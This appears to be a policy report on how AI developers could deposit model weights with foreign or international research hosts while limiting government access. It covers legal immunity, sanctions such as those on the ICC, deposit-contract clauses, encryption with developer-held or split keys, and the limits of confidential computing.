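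An organisation can also lose protection for documents that it shares. Britain's House of Lords held in 1987, in a case about the International Tin Council, that documents the council's officials had given to outsiders were no longer part of its inviolable archives. By that reasoning, a host could lose protection for a fine-tuned copy that it let a visiting scientist take home.

Countries don't have to respect immunity they never agreed to. If a treaty laboratory in Geneva opened a Boston office whose staff could copy the weights, a US court could treat the laboratory much like any other foreign organisation. A 1945 law lets the president grant immunity to international organisations in which the United States takes part, and withdraw it.

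The developer gets no immunity in any of these arrangements, so the US government can still demand a California company's own copy.

### Proposals for an international AI laboratory

Several proposals would create an international laboratory for advanced AI, often modelled on CERN. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested an "AI Safety Project" that would give safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models. They recognised that security and commercial concerns might make developers reluctant to share their models. Another proposal that year, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would put the most advanced AI development in a single, highly secure international facility.

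These proposals cover research and security in much more detail than legal immunity. They do not specify whether weights lent by a private company would count as part of the laboratory's inviolable archives, or who could consent to a search. A host would need both answers before accepting a deposit.

The European Commission started on a smaller scale in November 2025 with RAISE, a pilot that links existing European laboratories as a virtual institute. The laboratories remain under their own countries' laws, so RAISE would not make weights deposited with one of them any safer from national police.

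*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that if countries agreed to limit AI training, inspectors might need to rerun part of a company's work in a data centre that every side trusted not to leak secrets. It calls this "a tall order" and lists such data centres among the things governments need to start developing early. A treaty laboratory that held weights would face the same problem, because governments that distrusted each other would have to trust its hardware as well as its legal status.

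### What happened to the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague already has much of the legal protection that a treaty laboratory would want. It has 125 member states, and its agreement with the Netherlands makes the court's premises and archives inviolable. The United States never joined the court, which has investigated American and Israeli conduct. EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026) describes the main US objection, which is that a court created by treaty shouldn't try the nationals of a country that didn't consent.

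In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against people involved in those investigations. By the end of the year, the administration had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors. Justice Info's *Life under sanctions* (2026) calls sanctions a "powerful weapon". Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the list, said that American companies had closed his accounts and that even European banks had become wary of him.

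That May, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton. Microsoft acknowledged a process that led to Khan's disconnection, but said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It remains unclear who decided to disconnect him. Later that year, the court announced that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German alternative.

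On 9 October 2026 the US government sanctioned the court itself. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*, reports that the measures cut the court off from American financial services, technology companies and the dollar. American businesses have six months to end their dealings with it. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate against us".

Non-American companies are at risk too. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court warns in its *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) that banks, insurers and technology companies in Europe could face sanctions for serving the court. Amnesty International wants the court to have access to the European Central Bank so that the court can keep making payments, according to Amnesty International USA's *EU* (2026).

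The EU has a law for this situation, the Blocking Statute, which can forbid European companies to comply with specified foreign sanctions. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urged the Commission to apply it before the six months run out. But on 9 November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called it a last resort, and the Commission had no date for a decision (EconoTimes, *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating*, 2026). The statute also failed to protect trade with Iran from American sanctions in 2018, when many European companies left Iran anyway and SWIFT cut off several Iranian banks.

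A research host is much less likely to provoke sanctions than a court that investigates American soldiers. Washington would probably consider sanctioning a host only in a serious confrontation, for example if the host gave Chinese military researchers access to an American model. But Benjamin Thorne, a scholar interviewed in Anderson's *US sanctions* (2026), suggests that the administration may see the court as an "institutional pilot", which implies that other institutions could be sanctioned too. A sanctioned host may have a legal remedy, since three judges are suing to overturn both the sanctions against them and the executive order behind those sanctions, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

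### What a host would lose under sanctions

Suppose the United States imposed the same sanctions on a foundation in Geneva that held a California developer's weights and had 32 chips of its own and 40 staff. The sanctions would take effect without anyone entering the building, and the chips would keep running. But the developer could no longer send newer checkpoints. If it held the encryption keys, it couldn't release those either, so the host might be unable to restart the model after a power cut.

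The foundation's American researchers would have to leave or risk prosecution, because US citizens can't provide services to a sanctioned organisation. Its Swiss bank might close its account to protect the bank's dollar business. The host might therefore be unable to pay its staff long before its chips wore out.

A host can reduce this dependence in advance. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. They think most countries can realistically aim to run models on their own infrastructure, but not to keep up with the leaders in training them. A research host only needs to run and fine-tune deposited models, so it could buy its chips and spare parts before accepting the weights, use open-source software and keep a year's wages at a bank with little American business. It would still need American permission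 to get new chips.

Swiss data protection officers don't rely on Swiss law alone to protect public bodies' data. According to SlashGear's *Swiss Government Sounds The Alarm Bell Over Cloud Storage Security Risks*, their association, Privatim, recommends that public bodies use cloud services only if they encrypt the data themselves and the provider can't get the key. One of its reasons is the US CLOUD Act.

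### Open pressure and quiet access

Foreign hosting is most useful against a government that wants to get the weights secretly. A host in Geneva with no American staff or assets can refuse an American subpoena that a Boston host might have to obey without telling the developer. The prosecutor then has to explain the request to Swiss officials, the host can appeal, and the legal assistance treaty between the two countries limits how the prosecutor may use the weights.

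This protection helps developers outside the United States most. If a company in Paris deposited its weights in Boston, American courts would have within reach a copy they might otherwise struggle to get. A California developer benefits less because officials can still go to it directly, though it may resist harder than a host would.

Hosting abroad also removes some protection against American spies. US agencies generally need a court order to conduct a secret search inside the United States, but not to hack a foreign foundation's servers in Geneva for intelligence. The hacking would still be a crime under Swiss law. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the CIA had found a secret way into SWIFT's network in the late 1990s, before the Treasury sent any subpoenas.

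Immunity also doesn't keep hackers out. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which is based in Geneva, has an agreement with Switzerland that makes its archives inviolable. In January 2022, the committee discovered that hackers had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people. It never publicly identified the attackers.

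## What can a developer write into the deposit contract?

A developer can include duties that slow a government's demand, narrow it and make it harder to hide, but no clause can stop the demand, because the contract binds only the host and the developer. A prosecutor can still serve a subpoena on the host.

A choice-of-law clause doesn't limit a government's power over the host. If a Massachusetts host and a California developer agree that Swiss law governs their contract, Swiss law settles disputes between them, but federal agents can still search the building in Massachusetts. The clause may, however, decide who bears the loss when the host obeys a government order. In January 1986 President Reagan froze Libyan assets, and Bankers Trust, a New York bank, refused to pay out dollars that a Libyan bank held with it in London. An English judge ruled the following year that English law governed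 the London account, so the American freeze was no defence, and ordered Bankers Trust to pay about $292 million. A host that obeys one country's order could similarly owe damages in another.

The most useful clause may be a simple one that lets the host disclose weights only under a binding order. Officials often start with a phone call asking for voluntary help. The host's director can then cite the clause, and the official has to produce an order that the host's lawyers can read and perhaps challenge. The clause works less well in Britain, where the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 overrides duties of confidence when someone passes information to the intelligence services.

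### The EU's clause on government demands

The best working precedent comes from data protection. In June 2021 the European Commission adopted standard contractual clauses for companies that send personal data out of the EU. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled a year earlier that such companies must check whether surveillance law in the receiving country would defeat their contracts. Clause 15, which EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, publishes in full, applies when an authority makes a binding demand for the data, or when the recipient learns that officials have taken it directly. The recipient must:

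- promptly tell the sender who wants the data, on what legal basis, and how it has responded
- if the law forbids this, use its best efforts to get the ban waived, and keep a record of those efforts
- review whether the demand is lawful, challenge it if there are reasonable grounds, pursue appeals, and ask the court to suspend the demand in the meantime
- disclose nothing until the procedural rules require it, and then only the minimum the law permits.

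Clause 15 needs some changes before it suits weights. It covers only disclosure, so it would miss an order to run the model on officials' prompts. A duty to disclose the minimum means little when the useful part of a model is a single file, so the contract should rank the alternatives to handing over a copy. "Promptly" is also too vague for a file that officials can copy in half an hour. An adapted version might read:

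> If an authority demands that the host hand over the weights, do work with the model, or limit who may use it, the host shall send the developer a copy of the demand within 12 hours. If the law forbids this, the host shall ask for permission to send it and record each request. The host shall ask the authority to approach the developer first. It shall challenge any demand that it has reasonable grounds to contest, appeal once if it loses, and seek a stay until the court rules. If it must comply, it shall offer test results, then a supervised inspection, and a copy of the weights only if the authority lawfully refuses both. It shall ask the court to limit the use of whatever it provides.

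The deposit contract can require the host to ask officials to approach the developer first. Similar terms are already common in cloud contracts. Law Insider's *Challenges to Orders Sample Clauses* reproduces an older Microsoft term that requires the company to try to redirect a demand to the customer. The argument for redirecting demands is stronger for weights than for most data, because the developer has an identical copy.

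The duty to appeal addresses a problem seen in the Boston College case, where the college gave up part of its legal fight although two of the project's researchers, Ed Moloney and Anthony McIntyre, wanted to continue. But the phrase "reasonable grounds" still gives the host a lot of discretion. A developer could ask the host to bring a challenge on any ground that isn't frivolous, and the host should agree only if the developer pays for it.

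The last sentence of the sample clause covers protective orders, which can keep the weights on an isolated machine and limit access to named experts. It helps in a lawsuit, where a judge sets terms before anyone sees the weights, but it helps much less against a search warrant, which agents can carry out before the host gets a hearing.

### What Microsoft promised, and what it couldn't

Microsoft can afford far more lawyers than any research host, so its contracts are a good guide to the most a developer can expect a host to promise. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest in court any government order to suspend its European cloud services. It also said it would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if it lost the case. It had already promised to challenge demands for European customers' data wherever it had a legal basis, and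 to compensate customers if it disclosed their data in breach of EU law.

Microsoft made its promise about suspension a contract term in September 2025, but it lists only European governments and the European Commission as beneficiaries. A private institute renting Microsoft's servers would have to negotiate its own term.

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, the head of legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give French public bodies' data to the US government without France's consent. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he said he couldn't, but that Microsoft had never had to hand over such data. He said Microsoft could refuse legally unfounded demands but had to meet valid ones, and that it needed permission from the US authorities before telling the customer.

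The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records that members tried again in May 2026, asking several times whether Microsoft must hand over data once a US judge has rejected its challenge. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, repeated that the company contests demands and offered a more detailed written answer. She did say that Microsoft had disclosed a private company's data once in the past three years. Google Cloud's representative said more bluntly that the company cooperates when a judge orders it to.

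All of this is consistent with Microsoft's promises. A duty to contest an order ends when the final court rules. If that court upholds the order, the company must comply or break the law.

A French bill originally required public cloud contracts to guarantee that no foreign law could force the supplier to hand over data. An American company couldn't honestly give that guarantee. The Sénat's *La sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (2025) notes that the bill would indirectly exclude non-European suppliers. A Senate committee narrowed the requirement to sensitive data and delayed it until 2030. A developer could use a similar guarantee to screen hosts. It wouldn't block a government order, but a host that refused to sign would have to explain which government could force it to hand over the weights before the developer sent any.

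### Clauses that change a court's answer

A few clauses can affect what a government may demand, because US courts ask whether a person has the right or the practical ability to obtain a file. If a Canadian foundation keeps the weights in Toronto for a Boston institute, the contract can deny the Boston staff both the right and the practical ability to obtain them.

The contract should name the building, the machines and everyone with administrator rights, and require the developer's written consent to any change. These terms fail if people stop following them in practice. If a Boston engineer gets a temporary login to fix a fault and nobody cancels it, a judge may give the login more weight than the contract. The developer therefore needs the right to audit the host, including on its premises, as the EU clauses let the sender audit the recipient.

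Most developers would want a right to recall the weights, but a US court could treat that right as control over whatever the host must return. This matters mainly for fine-tuned copies and experiment logs that exist only at the host, since the developer already has the original weights. A litigant has a weaker argument for control if the contract lets the developer require the deletion of these copies and logs but not their return.

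A developer can ban onward transfer so that the host doesn't place a second copy of the weights under another government's jurisdiction. One option in the EU clauses requires a recipient to get specific written permission for each subcontractor, which must then accept equivalent duties. A deposit contract could apply the same rule to cloud companies, sister institutes and visiting scientists. The contract can't bind a government agency that has already obtained a copy.

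Marking the weights as a trade secret takes little effort and is modestly useful, though it doesn't stop officials from using the model themselves. It helps prove that the developer took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, which trade-secret law requires. Under a 1987 executive order, US agencies must generally notify the company that submitted confidential material before releasing it in response to a public records request. If the host produced the weights under a subpoena, the agency might notify the host rather than the developer, so the marking should name the developer and give a contact.

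The contract should also keep the developer as the owner of the deposited copy, and perhaps of the drives, because in the United States an owner can ask a court to return seized property. The host can also promise not to oppose the developer's attempt to join a case. But a contract can't give the developer a hearing where the court's rules deny it one, as Swiss rules often would.

### Why deletion has to be routine

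A short retention period protects weights better than a duty to contest demands, because the host cannot hand over a file that no longer exists. But the host must delete the weights on a schedule it set before it had reason to expect a demand.

Under 18 USC 1519, anyone who destroys a record or a storage device to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. The section also covers destruction in "contemplation" of an investigation, so the host can commit the crime before a subpoena arrives. Congress passed it in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron as a government inquiry approached. Shortly before the shredding, one of the firm's lawyers reminded staff to follow its document retention policy.

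In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction under an older law because the jury instructions hadn't required a finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The Court accepted that companies commonly have retention policies, partly to keep information from the government, and that managers can ordinarily tell employees to follow them. A host takes a legal risk if it ignores its retention schedule for a year and starts following it only when investigators call.

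A clause requiring the host to wipe the weights on receiving a demand would be about the worst a developer could draft, because it would put the intent to obstruct in writing and prosecutors could charge the developer as well as the host. The contract should instead require the host to stop any deletion as soon as it receives a demand or expects an investigation. Under the EU clauses, if local law forbids deletion, the recipient must keep protecting the data and use it only as that law requires. A host could lock the preserved copy away and bar its researchers from using it.

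The schedule matters most for fine-tuned copies, because they accumulate. If visitors make four a month and the host keeps each for two years, it ends up with:

4 × 24 = 96 copies.

If the host deletes each fine-tuned copy after a month, it has about four at a time, but another team can't check a published result on the same copy. The host could keep the training data and settings, which take up little space, and rebuild the fine-tuned model while it still has the original weights. It can't do that after the deposit ends, so a developer that wants early deletion is asking researchers to give up some of the replication that made a deposit attractive.

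### Transparency statements and warrant canaries

Clause 15 also requires a recipient to provide regular figures on the demands it has received, where the law allows, but the law often doesn't allow this for secret demands. In the May 2026 hearing, Google Cloud's representative said that US rules limited the company to reporting broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. Microsoft says that US providers can neither confirm nor deny receiving a particular secret demand.

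A warrant canary is an attempt to get around a secrecy order. The host regularly publishes a statement that it has received no secret demand, and stops publishing it if one arrives. Riseup, a small non-profit email provider in Seattle, let its canary lapse in late 2016. In February 2017 it confirmed that it had received two sealed FBI warrants with secrecy orders and had complied with them after running out of legal options. For months, its users had known only that something might be wrong.

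No US court has decided whether the government can make an organisation keep publishing a statement that has become false. Supporters of warrant canaries argue that the Constitution bars the government from compelling lies, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the government could stop Twitter from publishing exact numbers of national security demands. Canaries are riskier in Britain, where the host can commit a crime by revealing that a warrant exists, and in Australia, which has banned statements about whether certain warrants exist.

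If a research host has only one depositor, letting its canary lapse practically tells that developer about the demand, and a judge could treat that as a disclosure. Riseup's lapse identified nobody because it had many thousands of users. A warned developer also can't do much except stop sending new checkpoints. A canary is worth having only where local lawyers consider it lawful, and no other protection should depend on it.

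### Changes in the law, and who pays

The EU clauses require the recipient to warn the sender if a new law would stop the recipient from keeping its promises. The sender can then suspend transfers and end the contract. Suspending transfers of weights protects only future checkpoints, because the host already has the earlier ones. A developer should therefore ask for an earlier trigger, such as the introduction of a bill in parliament or a change in who funds the host. Deleting the weights is also legally safer at that stage, when nobody expects a demand.

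A developer could use a minor legal change as an excuse to end research that embarrassed it. The host should therefore insist that a suspension go no further than the new law makes necessary, and that an arbitrator can review it quickly.

The developer should pay for legal challenges to government demands, since otherwise the host can fight them only until its money runs out. If the host sends a bill for $300,000 of emergency legal work, the developer can guess that a demand has arrived, and the host may have broken a secrecy order. The developer can avoid this by paying a fixed annual amount to an independent law firm that doesn't report to it. The developer can also agree to cover the host's losses from complying with the contract. But courts may refuse to enforce a promise to reimburse criminal fines, so the developer can't expect the host's staff to defy a valid order.

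### If the host obeys, has it broken the contract?

A host that hands over weights under a government order usually hasn't breached the deposit contract. Most confidentiality agreements permit disclosures that the law compels. Without such a term, US courts can still excuse the host if the order makes its promise impracticable to keep and the host neither caused the problem nor accepted the risk. Some laws, such as the Defense Production Act, also protect the host directly.

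The host can still be liable for how it complies with a government demand. If it could have told the developer about a subpoena and didn't, or sent the whole model when the order covered only test results, it has broken the contract. The developer would then have to prove its loss, which is difficult if the subpoena was valid and a challenge would have failed. The contract can instead set the damages for a missed notice in advance, say at $500,000. Courts generally enforce such a term if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm and not a punishment.

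Damages are a poor remedy for a leak. Take the model discussed earlier, for which a leak would cost the developer $1.4 billion in profit. If the host has $20 million in reserves and $50 million in insurance, it can pay at most:

$70 million ÷ $1.4 billion = 5% of the loss.

The developer would first have to prove that the file leaked from the host and not from its own servers. If the file leaked from an agency that had obtained it lawfully, the host would probably owe nothing. The developer also couldn't easily sue the agency under trade secret law, because the main federal statute doesn't prohibit lawful government activity.

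### Does the developer own the weights?

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright largely doesn't protect model weights. Copyright covers creative expression, and a court could see weights as purely functional. If it did, a licence that relies on copyright would have nothing to license. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright doesn't protect.

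Their argument is about the public terms that developers attach to their models. A deposit contract has a stronger legal basis because the host negotiates it, receives a secret and promises to keep it. US courts have generally let claims for breach of confidence proceed even where copyright law would block a claim about copying alone. The developer should therefore base the contract on confidentiality and trade-secret law rather than on a copyright licence.

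The lack of copyright would hurt a developer most after a leak. When LLaMA's weights spread online in 2023, Meta used a copyright notice to get GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove a tool for downloading them. No court ruled on whether Meta had a copyright in the weights. Copyright would also give a developer a specific right to compensation if the US government copied its work without permission. Without copyright, the developer would have to rely on the less certain claim that the government took a trade secret.

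Henderson and Lemley also point out that terms of use bind only the people who deal with the company. If a visiting scientist signs an agreement only with the host, the developer may have no contract claim against her. Each visitor should make a short promise of confidentiality directly to the developer.

### A secret warrant in London

If GCHQ serves an equipment interference warrant on a host in London, the host can't tell the developer, so the notice clause fails. The clause letting the developer join a challenge also fails, because the developer doesn't know about the warrant.

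The host calls its independent law firm, which the warrant's secrecy rules allow. The lawyers ask GCHQ for permission to inform the developer, and suggest that GCHQ approach the developer directly. GCHQ refuses to do either. The host can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but a complaint doesn't by itself suspend the warrant. GCHQ could have its copy of the weights by Monday evening.

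The most helpful clauses are those the host followed before GCHQ's demand. Because of them, it has four fine-tuned copies to lose instead of 96, and its staff can't access a second site. The host can keep a record of what GCHQ took, and the contract requires it to tell the developer if the secrecy ever ends. If GCHQ hacks the machines without telling the host, these later duties may never apply.

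### An export letter in Massachusetts

Suppose the Commerce Department sends the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, and the host in Massachusetts has the same ten researchers as before. The letter isn't secret, so the contract can do much more. It requires the developer to forward the letter within hours, even if Commerce addressed it only to the developer. The host locks out the four foreign researchers that evening, using a list of researchers' immigration statuses that it keeps for this purpose.

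The other six can lawfully continue, but without a clause protecting their access, a nervous developer might suspend the whole deposit. The contract should let the developer restrict only what the letter restricts, and should bar the developer from ordering the weights deleted while Commerce may be investigating.

A duty to apply for licences is more useful than a duty to challenge the letter, because Commerce may withdraw the letter before a judge rules. The developer has the technical details that Commerce will ask for, and the host knows what each researcher does, so the contract should require them to file together within perhaps five working days.

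The contract can also add the lost time to the end of the deposit. If the letter stays in force for 18 days, as the one in June did, a German scientist on a six-week visit can make up those 18 days at the end if her visa and her university allow her to stay.

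## Can technical design leave the host with nothing useful to hand over?

Technical design can leave the host with nothing useful to hand over while the model is switched off. If the host stores the weights in an encrypted file and the developer keeps the key, officials who take the file can't run the model. But the weights must be decrypted while researchers use the model. A government that controls the building during a session may be able to capture them then, or can make the host run the model for it.

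### How developer-held keys work

With developer-held keys, every research session follows the same steps:

1. Before delivery, the developer encrypts the weights with a random key. The host stores only the encrypted file.
2. When researchers want to work, the host asks the developer to release the key for that session.
3. The host's machine decrypts the weights into its memory, and the researchers run their experiments.
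4. At the end, the machine erases the key and the decrypted weights. It encrypts any fine-tuned copy with a new key that only the developer keeps.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) suggests keeping the server that holds the key offline until a model has to load. It also recommends logging each use of the key, which would help a developer notice a session that no researcher had booked.

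Between sessions, the host can answer a subpoena by handing over the encrypted file, and US courts generally don't punish people for failing to do something impossible. The European Data Protection Board's *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (2021) treats encrypted storage as effective protection for personal data sent to countries with excessive surveillance powers, if the encryption is strong and only the sender, or someone it trusts in a safe jurisdiction, controls the keys. It also warns that a US company's duty to hand over data under Section 702 may extend to any keys in its possession, custody or control.

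A host could control a key that it doesn't hold. If the contract entitles the host to the key on request, a US court might order the host to request it. The developer therefore needs the right to refuse a session for reasons listed in the contract, such as signs of a government demand.

The third step is the weak point because an administrator of an ordinary machine can copy the key or the weights from memory during a session, so officials can order the administrator to do it.

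### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing runs the model in a secure enclave that the machine's administrators can't read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements about itself. The chip also makes a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

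The signed statements make remote attestation possible. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, signs it and sends it to the developer with a temporary public key. If the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved, the developer encrypts the key that decrypts the weights so that only that enclave can read it. If officials order an administrator to add a program that copies the weights to a disk, the fingerprint changes and the developer withholds the key.

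Google has tried this with closed weights. In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini Flash Lite model in an enclave that hid the weights from the evaluators and their prompts from Google. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the British institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

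The Google pilot is weak evidence about independent hosts, because the enclave ran in Google's own cloud. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and the evaluators had to accept some proprietary code they couldn't inspect. The model ran on a single H100 chip, but Trask and colleagues expect larger models to need clusters of protected machines, which they haven't yet tried.

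The evaluators in the pilot only sent prompts. Interpretability researchers would need approved software that can read or change activations. Chip makers also disable many debugging and profiling tools inside enclaves. A developer could approve a general research toolkit once, but a toolkit that can read any part of a model could also output its weights. Limiting how much data leaves the enclave would help. At one gigabyte a day, exporting a two-terabyte model would take about five and a half years. However, researchers would then have to do most of their analysis inside the enclave.

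Speed is a smaller problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same B200 machine with protection on and off. Protection slowed a well-configured model by about 1–3%, but standard software settings could raise the loss to 30–40%. Training slowed by 10–13%, which is a rough guide to how much fine-tuning would slow. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports losses of 13–27% when serving models on the newer B300 chips. Changing a single setting recovered over half the loss in one test. All four researchers work for companies in the confidential computing business.

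Both papers found that the chips calculate at nearly full speed and that most of the delay comes from moving data. Interpretability work may therefore slow down more than chat, because it often copies activations out of the chip. On a B300, protection cut the speed of such copying through one channel from 57 to 12 gigabytes a second. This is inconvenient but tolerable for a research host.

Eight B300 chips have about 2.3 terabytes of usable memory between them, so a two-terabyte model would just fit on one machine. However, Yin and Wang point out that the developer can't yet verify the software that manages the connections between the chips. A research host would run that software on its own machine.

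### Splitting the key between three countries

A developer can also divide the encryption key so that no single organisation can unlock the weights. Suppose a host in Toronto stores an encrypted model. The host, the developer in California and a law firm in Geneva each hold one share of the key, and any two shares can rebuild it.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. A toy version uses numbers from 0 to 10, starting again from 0 after 10. Let the key be 7, and pick a second number at random, say 4. Each holder's share is the key plus the random number multiplied by the holder's position:

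- Toronto: 7 + (1 × 4) = 11, which becomes 0
- California: 7 + (2 × 4) = 15, which becomes 4
- Geneva: 7 + (3 × 4) = 19, which becomes 8.

Toronto and California can subtract their shares to find the random number, 4, and then work back to the key, 7. California's share alone, which is also 4, reveals nothing about the key, because every key from 0 to 10 fits that share with some choice of random number.

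In the real version, each of the three shares is 32 bytes, for a total of 96 bytes. Splitting the weights in the same way would produce three shares of two terabytes each. The Toronto host would have to bring in a second share for every session, and each transfer would take about half an hour. Cutting the file into three pieces would save space, but each holder would have a readable third of the model.

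If Canadian police seize everything in Toronto between sessions, they get the encrypted file and one share. That leaves about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, as many as if they had no share. To get a second share, they must ask the United States or Switzerland for help, or persuade a holder to cooperate.

Governments often help each other. The EDPB accepts splitting personal data between companies in different countries only if there is no evidence that the authorities there work together to obtain all the pieces, and the same reasoning applies to a split key. Canada has legal assistance treaties with both the United States and Switzerland, so the arrangement in this example is less a guarantee than a way to gain time and a chance to object.

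Each holder should check the enclave's attestation report before sending their share directly to the enclave. If the holders sent their shares to the host's staff instead, the staff could rebuild the key and keep it. Changing the key later wouldn't help if officials had already copied the file encrypted with the old key.

Splitting the key also changes who controls the research. Any two holders can block a session by refusing to take part. The host and the law firm can start one without the developer, so research can continue if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws for a bad reason. But this means the developer has no veto unless every session requires its share.

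If researchers use the model for eight hours a week, the weights are readable on site for:

8 ÷ 168 = 4.8% of the time.

A search at a random moment would find readable weights about one time in 20. But officials can choose when to search, and the host's booking calendar would show them when the weights will be readable.

### What officials can do with a running model

Officials with a warrant can open the machine, and current enclaves aren't built to withstand that. In 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that place a small device between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that these enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, which lets an attacker extract secrets. On some Intel chips, the attacker can steal the key that signs attestation reports. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers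 said TEE.fail also breaks attestation for Nvidia's chips.

This gives a government a way to capture a later session. Officials could enter the Toronto site on Monday with a secrecy order, fit the device and extract the signing key. On Thursday they could use the signing key to forge a report from their own machine. The developer would see the approved fingerprint and release its own key to the officials' machine.

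The manufacturers don't promise to prevent such physical attacks. *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that Intel considers them out of scope, and AMD takes the same position. Sakurai doesn't expect a robust hardware fix soon and proposes that the organisation guarding a machine certify that the machine belongs to it. This would help against a thief who passes off his own machine as the host's, but not against a warrant, because the host's certificate would still be valid while officials worked on the machine.

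The weights are also unencrypted in the graphics chips' memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that Nvidia's chips control which software can read this memory but don't encrypt its contents, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. This memory is harder to probe than an ordinary memory module because it sits in the same package as the processor. But outsiders can't easily judge how well the protection would hold up because, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Nvidia discloses too little about the design.

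An enclave's guarantees also depend on the chip maker and the machine's operator not working together against the user. A government with power over both could order them to cooperate. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so the US government is best placed to try this. However, the FBI's dispute with Apple left it unclear how far a US court can make a company defeat its own security.

If officials order the host to run their prompts during an ordinary session, an enclave that hides researchers' prompts from the developer would hide the officials' prompts too. The developer could ask for a daily count of prompts, or for the prompts themselves, but researchers would then lose some or all of their privacy.

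A government could also object to the design, as Britain did when it served its notice on Apple. None of these measures protects the developer's own copy, which the developer's home government can still demand.

### Does confidential computing change the regulators' answer?

In 2021 the EDPB considered a cloud company that needs personal data "in the clear" to do its work and operates in a country whose authorities have excessive powers. It could not envision a technical measure that would effectively protect the data from those authorities. It concluded that encrypting the data in storage and in transit isn't enough if the company also has the keys. But it acknowledged that later technology might remove the need for readable data.

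Confidential computing partly prevents the host from handing over anything useful. The chip still needs readable weights, but the host's staff don't, so a host that receives an ordinary subpoena can hand over no more during a session than between sessions. The forum post *Private ai clouds are the future of inference* goes further.

The post claims that a subpoena can't reach users' queries on such systems. That is plausible for a subpoena, which requires a company to hand over what it already has. But the claim is too optimistic for an order that makes the company help officials get into the machine.

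The EDPB's conclusion therefore still applies when a determined government has access to the building. Scher and Thiergart similarly warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, although enclaves could one day let rival countries test each other's models.

The EDPB also notes that authorities can store encrypted data until they can decrypt it, a particular concern with public-key encryption. A deposit uses public-key encryption to deliver the key that decrypts the weights. Officials who record that exchange and copy the encrypted file could wait until they can break the encryption. This matters less for weights than for medical records, since a model may be obsolete within a few years.

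### Depositing less

A developer can also deposit an older model, which officials have less reason to want. Researchers keep full access to its weights, so they can develop interpretability methods, fine-tune it and repeat each other's experiments. But they can't learn from it whether the newest model has a dangerous capability that the old one lacked, and a finding about the old model may not hold for its successor. If open-weight models are just as capable, the deposit is mainly useful for studying that developer's own training methods and past products.

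Another option is to send the host recorded activations instead of weights. The developer runs the model on an agreed set of texts and saves the intermediate values. Officials who seize the recordings can't run the model, though the recordings might help someone train an imitation. The files can be surprisingly large. For a model with 100 layers and 16,384 values per layer, at two bytes each, every token takes up:

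100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 megabytes.

One million tokens, roughly the length of several novels, would fill 3.3 terabytes, more than the two-terabyte model itself.

Researchers can search these recordings for patterns, such as a signal that appears when the model gives a false answer. But they can't test whether the signal causes the false answer, because they can't change the signal and see whether the answer changes. They also can't compute gradients or fine-tune the model, and to try a new prompt they have to ask the developer for another recording.

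The developer can instead keep the weights and give researchers remote access. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* describes one such system, in which a researcher proposes a question and the model's owner approves it before it runs.

The non-profit OpenMined built the software used in Google's pilot, according to the same 2025 paper. The host's government could seize the researchers' results or order a researcher to submit the government's questions, but it would find no weights on the host's machines. The developer could also close the account as soon as it noticed the interference.

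If the developer allows it, remote access can support almost any experiment, including fine-tuning and changes to activations. Interpretability researchers lose the most, because they often decide what to try next after seeing the last result, and waiting for approval each time slows them down. Replication also depends on the developer keeping the same version available.
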